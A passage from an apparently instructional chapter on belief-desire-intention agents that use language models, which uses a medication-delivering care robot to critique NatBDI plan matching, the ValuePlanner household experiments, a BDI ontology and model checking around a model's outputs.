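| Revising beliefs | Notice that a new note contradicts an old one | 7 |
| Generating options | Suggest asking whether the dose can wait | 0 |
| Filtering intentions | Drop a goal that clashes with one already adopted | 3 |
| Planning | Write a delivery plan, or choose between two | 62 |

No work in the survey used machine learning for a separate step of generating options, although a new idea could help the robot most at this step. Agiollo and Omicini suggest that researchers avoid this use because models are unreliable and may propose something impossible or irrelevant. They recommend letting a model generate options and a symbolic program check them. They add that in many agents, a language model already generates options implicitly while it plans. The nurse then can't see which options the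 model generated and dropped.

A model can also just translate messages and leave the decisions to the agent. Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, in *Let Me Talk to You!*, present ChatBDI, which lets new and existing Jason agents understand and write messages in ordinary language. The nurse could write "leave her be till nine", and the robot would receive a goal that its usual plans can handle. But if the model mistranslates the message as a goal to stay out of the bedroom until nine, the robot may withhold an urgent dose that the nurse had not thought about.

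### Matching plans written in English

In an ordinary BDI program, a plan applies only if its context condition matches the agent's beliefs symbol by symbol. Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso (2024), in *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments*, replace this test with a language model. Their architecture, NatBDI, stores beliefs as English sentences and plans in a fixed English template. A plan for the care robot could look like this:

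```
IF your task is to deliver the medicine
CONSIDERING the resident is in the bedroom
AND the resident is asleep
THEN:
PLAN TO fetch the medicine
speak softly
hand over the medicine
```

In the plan's body, "PLAN TO" marks a subgoal, and the other lines are actions. *Contemporary Agent Technology (2025)* presents people's ability to change plans without extensive retraining as an advantage of NatBDI. A nurse could probably correct this plan without learning AgentSpeak.

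Suppose the robot believes "the woman is lying in bed with her eyes closed". A language-inference model compares this sentence with "the resident is asleep" and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. NatBDI treats the last two answers alike. The plan applies if every sentence in its context follows from at least one belief:

⋀<sub>*c*</sub> ⋁<sub>*b*</sub> follows(*c*, *b*),

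where *c* runs over the context sentences and *b* over the beliefs. With two context sentences and ten beliefs, the model makes 20 comparisons.

"Follows" has a loose meaning here. Ichida and colleagues give the example of a report that several airlines in a poll saw their costs grow. Most people would conclude that some companies in the poll reported higher costs, although an airline could see its costs grow without reporting it. Similarly, most people would conclude that the woman is asleep, but she may only be resting.

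The formula also considers one belief at a time. Suppose a plan for stopping the delivery applies when "the pill is dangerous with a drug the resident takes". One belief names the pill and another names the new drug. Neither implies danger by itself, so NatBDI would not select the plan even if its language model encoded the fact that the two drugs interact. Somebody would have to add a step that combines beliefs before matching them.

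Ichida and colleagues tested NatBDI on two tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of primary-school science. One task was to find a non-living thing and put it in a container, and the other was to melt a substance. When no written plan applied, the agent used a policy it had learned by trial and error. Without any written plans, it scored 0.66 out of 1 on the finding task and 0.03 on melting. With 30 plans for finding and 13 for melting, it scored 0.98 and 0.67. The researchers based the plans on worked solutions to these tasks, so much of the improvement comes from human knowledge rather than the language model.

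The quality of the matching still made a large difference. With all the written plans in place, they tried three inference models:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on a standard inference test | Finding | Melting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 22 million | 82.2% | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| BERT | 110 million | 84.6% | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| RoBERTa | 355 million | 90.8% | 0.98 | 0.67 |

A modest gain in accuracy nearly tripled the melting score. A wrong match can lead the agent to select an irrelevant plan or leave it with none, which makes later subgoals unreachable. If an agent needed six matches in a row and got each right 95 per cent of the time, it would get all six right only 0.95<sup>6</sup> ≈ 74 per cent of the time. These models are small by current standards, and larger ones should make fewer mistakes. But any remaining errors also affect the conditions that protect the woman, such as the one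 about her being asleep.

The learned policy is a further risk because the conditions in the written plans don't apply to it. If no plan matched, a care robot built this way would start choosing actions one by one, and it might ring the bell when it should call the nurse.

### A planner that chooses its own goals

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, give a language model a larger role. Their system, ValuePlanner, controls an agent in a simulated home. The agent has no instructions and must decide what to do. They don't present the system as a BDI agent, but it divides the work similarly. A language model deliberates about which states to bring about, and a conventional planning program finds the actions to reach them.

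The agent has seven values, which Zhang and colleagues adapted from Schwartz's ten:

| Value | What it favours | Relation to Schwartz's list |
|---|---|---|
| Physiological security | Food, rest and comfort | Half of security |
| Environmental security | Safe and orderly surroundings | Half of security |
| Hedonism | Immediate pleasure | Unchanged |
| Stimulation | Novelty and exploration | Unchanged |
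| Achievement | Learning and finishing projects | Unchanged |
| Stewardship | Looking after the home | Benevolence and conformity combined |
| Enrichment | Doing everyday things with care | New, partly from self-direction |

Because the agent lives alone, the experiment omits power, tradition and universalism, and treats benevolence, which normally concerns other people, as part of looking after the house. These choices are sensible for the experiment, but none of the seven remaining values represents what a care robot most needs to consider, which is another person's health and her right to decide for herself.

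Each agent has a persona, a list of seven weights that says how much it cares about each value. It tries to maximize

ΔV = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>* · ΔV<sub>*i*,*t*</sub>,

where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of value *i* and ΔV<sub>*i*,*t*</sub> is how much step *t* promotes or demotes it. This is a weighted sum, so many small pleasures can outweigh a serious loss. Unlike the meal robot's annotations, the effects don't come from a programmer. The language model estimates them from a description of the situation, which lets it take context into account. Reading a book, for example, contributes more to enrichment if the agent has turned on the light.

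The system works as follows:

1. A generator, which is the language model GPT-4.1, proposes a sequence of subgoals. Each must describe a lasting state, such as a cup being full of water, and not the actions that lead to it.
2. A critic, which is the same model with different instructions, asks whether another sequence would gain more value and whether this one is efficient and possible. The generator then revises it. In the main experiments, they repeat this four times.
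3. A planner called Fast Downward searches for actions that achieve the next subgoal.
4. If the planner fails, the language model corrects the subgoal. If the agent achieves it, the model reviews the remaining subgoals in the new situation and may merge or reorder them.

The planner prevents many elementary mistakes. If the language model sets the subgoal of sitting on something that isn't a seat, the planner won't find a way to do it. Zhang and colleagues stop the planner after 15 seconds, so it may also fail because it ran out of time. A failure therefore doesn't prove that the subgoal is unreachable, although they describe it as proof.

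The planner also doesn't use the weights, because its only inputs are the subgoal and the state of the home. If the care robot's subgoal were that the woman has her pill, the planner could choose the bell over the soft voice, however much weight her comfort had. The critic wouldn't detect this, because it checks the subgoals before the planner has chosen any actions. A designer could add "the woman is not startled" to the subgoal, or penalize noisy actions in the planner.

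### What the household experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues combined five personas with two starting conditions, such as "rested and full" and "exhausted and hungry", to make ten scenarios. They compared ValuePlanner with four other ways of using a language model, all given the same descriptions of the values. ReAct chooses one subgoal at a time, Plan-and-Solve makes a complete plan and doesn't revise it, Reflexion repairs its plan after a failure, and D2A generates three plans and picks the best.

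| Method | Value gain | Match with assigned weights | Different kinds of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.60 | 0.81 | 7.27 |
| Reflexion | 11.48 | 0.76 | 10.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 11.80 | 0.79 | 10.6 |
| D2A | 11.91 | 0.75 | 10.10 |
| ValuePlanner | 17.08 | 0.80 | 16.07 |

ValuePlanner gained about 43 per cent more value than D2A, the next-best system. Most of this lead seems to come from the critic. ValuePlanner scored 12.42 without it and 14.61 with two rounds of criticism. Reviewing the plan during execution did not raise the score. A version without these reviews scored 18.30, although it failed to execute 5.13 per cent of its steps, compared with 2.97 per cent for the full system. The difference in score between these two versions may be due to chance, because both varied widely between runs (with standard deviations above 7). Zhang and colleagues argue that the reviews make behaviour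 more coherent in ways the score doesn't measure.

The total also favours agents that do more, because each useful step adds to it, and the critic prompts the generator to look for missed opportunities. Without a figure for value gained per action, the results don't show whether ValuePlanner chose better steps or just more of them.

The "thinking" version of GPT-5 scored both the value gain and the match with the weights. For the value gain, it went through each record step by step and gave every value a number from −10 to 10. The program then multiplied these numbers by the agent's weights. A language model can score long and varied behaviour, but it may share biases with the model that made the plans. If both rate tidying as more beneficial than people do, the agent will tidy and receive a high score for it.

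Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the scores with human opinion. Thirteen people looked at pairs of records and said which did more for each value and which was better overall. Their judgments correlated strongly with the model's scores. This gives the scoring some support, but only from 20 comparisons in a home where nobody could be harmed. People who agree on comparisons like these, such as that reading is more enriching than wiping a table again, might still disagree about whether to wake a patient.

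The instructions have another weakness for care work. The generator and critic receive an explanation that describes a score from 0 to 10 for each value. On that scale, a plan that harms a value can't score lower than one that doesn't affect it. The critic's other instructions do mention temporary losses, and the evaluator can give negative scores. But a care robot's critic should also be able to record harm, because it reviews the plan before the robot acts.

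### Does the agent keep to its ranking?

The match with the assigned weights tests more directly than value gain whether an agent has followed its priorities. An agent could neglect its most important value and still achieve a high value gain by doing a great deal for the others. To measure the match, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 infer from the agent's actions how it ranked the seven values. They compared this ranking with the assigned one using a weighted form of Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 when one is the reverse of the other to 1 when they are identical.

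ValuePlanner scored 0.80, no better than ReAct's 0.81. The critic helped the agent do more of what it valued, but there is no sign that it made the agent follow its ranking more closely. In the unweighted form of the measure, 0.80 would mean that about two of the 21 pairs formed by the seven values were in the wrong order. That may not matter if the agent only plays before it cleans, but it would matter if the agent reversed the order of the woman's health and her comfort.

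The evaluator's instructions are to ignore the explicit table of weights and rely on behaviour alone. If the table was in its input, it may have influenced the answers and made all five methods look more faithful than they were.

In another test, people judged ValuePlanner's ranking of its values from 16 records of its behaviour, with three judgments per record. They didn't know the assigned weights, but their answers were clearly more accurate than random orderings. Zhang and colleagues also moved weight from hedonism to stewardship in steps of 0.1. As they did so, the agent gained less pleasure and did more for the home.

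These experiments barely test the ranking, because an agent alone at home can eat, then clean, then play a game, and so serve several values in one evening. The care robot sometimes has to sacrifice one value for another, possibly while someone argues with it. The experiments also don't test whether a model acts on the priorities it states, since Zhang and colleagues assigned the weights and never asked the models for their own.

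Engineers could test the care robot by writing 100 cases in which one option is better for the woman's health and the other for her autonomy, and telling the model which value comes first. They would repeat each case with the options in reverse order, in different words, and with a visitor pressing for the wrong choice. Suppose the model follows the ranking in 95 cases when nobody objects but in only 70 when the visitor insists. The engineers should report the two figures separately, because the average of 82.5 would hide the drop.

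They could test its stated priorities by leaving out the assigned ranking. They would ask the model in general terms whether health or autonomy matters more, then give it the same 100 cases. If it answers that autonomy matters more but chooses health in 60 of them, its answer is a poor predictor of its choices. Before concluding that it has different priorities, they should ask it to predict the effects of each option. It may have ranked autonomy first throughout but assumed that the woman wouldn't mind being woken.

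### Writing down what the agent has in mind

An agent's commitments are easier to check if it records them in a standard form. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) provides a vocabulary for this, which defines 22 classes of thing, such as belief, desire, intention, plan and justification, and 71 relations between them. A belief can motivate a desire, an intention can fulfil that desire and specify a plan, and each can have a time during which it holds.

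The ontology's 18 design questions include which beliefs motivated a desire and what triggered a mental process. None is about values or priorities. A programmer could store a value as the justification for an intention, but the ontology wouldn't represent it as something to compare with other values.

Zuppiroli and colleagues tested whether including the ontology in the instructions helps the language model GPT-4o. They started with a collection of more than 10,000 to-do items, kept 47 on which human judges agreed about place and time, and made 13 test cases from these by hand. Nine tested whether the model could find contradictions, and four whether it could describe an agent's reasoning in the ontology's terms.

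With the ontology, the model found contradictions that it otherwise missed in two of the nine cases, and the results for the other seven didn't change. One of the two improvements is debatable. The model flagged that somebody can't check into a hotel while at home, both with and without the ontology. It flagged buying water filters at work as a contradiction only with the ontology, but people can order water filters from their desks. Zuppiroli and colleagues call the experiment a proof of feasibility. They acknowledge that the sample is small and that they can't separate the effect of the ontology from that of the longer instructions.

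In one of the modelling cases, a banking app reports that someone called Ghadeh has requested $250. In GPT-4o's record, this event leads to a belief about the request, a desire to pay and an intention to pay. An auditor can see what triggered each step. But the printed record gives no reason for wanting to pay, so it doesn't help the auditor judge whether the agent should have been suspicious. The record also contains a loop, in which the intention triggers the process that produced it.

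Small spelling errors can also break links in the record. In the hotel example, the model links an intention to a desire with the relation `fulfills`, but the ontology's name for it is `fulfils`. A person would hardly notice the difference, but a program searching for `fulfils` would not find the link. Anyone who uses the ontology this way should therefore validate the model's output before storing it.

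The ontology also lets an agent hold two intentions that can't both succeed. Zuppiroli and colleagues left conflict between intentions undefined in the axioms, the logical rules that everything in the ontology must obey, to keep the vocabulary flexible and let agents have incompatible intentions "before committing". A separate reasoning program or a language model is supposed to find the contradiction from the context.

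An ontology that accepts incompatible intentions fits poorly with Bratman's account, where an intention is already a commitment and rules out incompatible options. Such intentions are closer to desires. The care robot could store an intention to hand over the pill at eight and another to let the woman sleep until nine, and the ontology would accept both. There is an argument for leaving a language model to find the conflict, since it may know that people can't swallow pills in their sleep even when no programmer has written that rule. But GPT-4o missed some contradictions even in a small test. For conflicts that could harm somebody, the programmer should add explicit rules and use the language model to look for other conflicts.

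### What the structure can guarantee

In *The Cognitive Hourglass*, Ricci, Mariani and colleagues (2024) argue for keeping beliefs, desires and intentions whatever technology runs underneath. That would include a language model that reads the agent's messages, proposes its goals and writes its plans. They compare these concepts to the narrow neck of an hourglass, with many kinds of application above and many kinds of AI below. Keeping the concepts lets people understand and control different agents in the same terms.

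In the care robot, the language model's proposal has to become an explicit goal or intention before it can affect anything. The nurse can see that the robot intends to wake the woman at eight and can cancel that intention. The intention also persists, so the robot doesn't have to query the model again at every step and risk getting a different answer partway through.

Engineers can use model checking on the program around the language model. Suppose the model may answer only "wake her", "wait" or "ask the nurse", and the program rejects anything else. The checker can try all three answers at every decision, so it needs no information about how the model chooses. Four decisions give 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 sequences. If the robot never rings the bell while it believes she is asleep, in any sequence and for any combination of beliefs that might arrive, engineers have proved that this holds whatever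 the model answers.

This check doesn't prove that the model will give the right answer. A model that always answered "wait" would pass it and might leave the woman without an urgent dose. The belief that she is asleep may also come from the language model. If the model infers from "she was up at six" in the night nurse's notes that she is awake now, the rule about the bell won't apply.

Explicit weights don't settle the choice either if the model estimates the effects. Suppose the robot gives health a weight of 0.6 and autonomy 0.4, and the model scores each effect from −10 to 10:

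| Option | Health | Autonomy | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake her | 5 | −4 | 1.4 |
| Wait | 0 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Wake her, if the model scores the loss of autonomy one point higher | 5 | −5 | 1.0 |

The robot wakes her if it uses the first estimate and waits if it uses the second, although it applies the same weights correctly both times. Zhang and colleagues instruct their models to give the same events the same score every time, but they report no test of how consistent the scores are. An engineer could test this by having the model score each morning's events 20 times and counting how often the robot's choice changes. This test would not detect scores that are consistently too high or too low.

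A reason written by the model has similar limits. If the model adds "she prefers to be up early" to the record, the nurse can check whether this is true, but she can't tell from the record whether the model would have chosen differently without it. To find out, an engineer has to remove that belief and run the case again.

The programmer can therefore give the language model more authority over some decisions than others. The model can suggest asking the nurse, because a bad suggestion does little harm and she can decline. It can also estimate which of two quiet plans the woman would find more pleasant. But a clinician should set the latest safe time for a dose, and that limit should be stored in ordinary code, where the model can't change it to make the woman more comfortable. If the model interprets a message in a way that would change the limit, the robot should ask a person to confirm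 the interpretation before acting.
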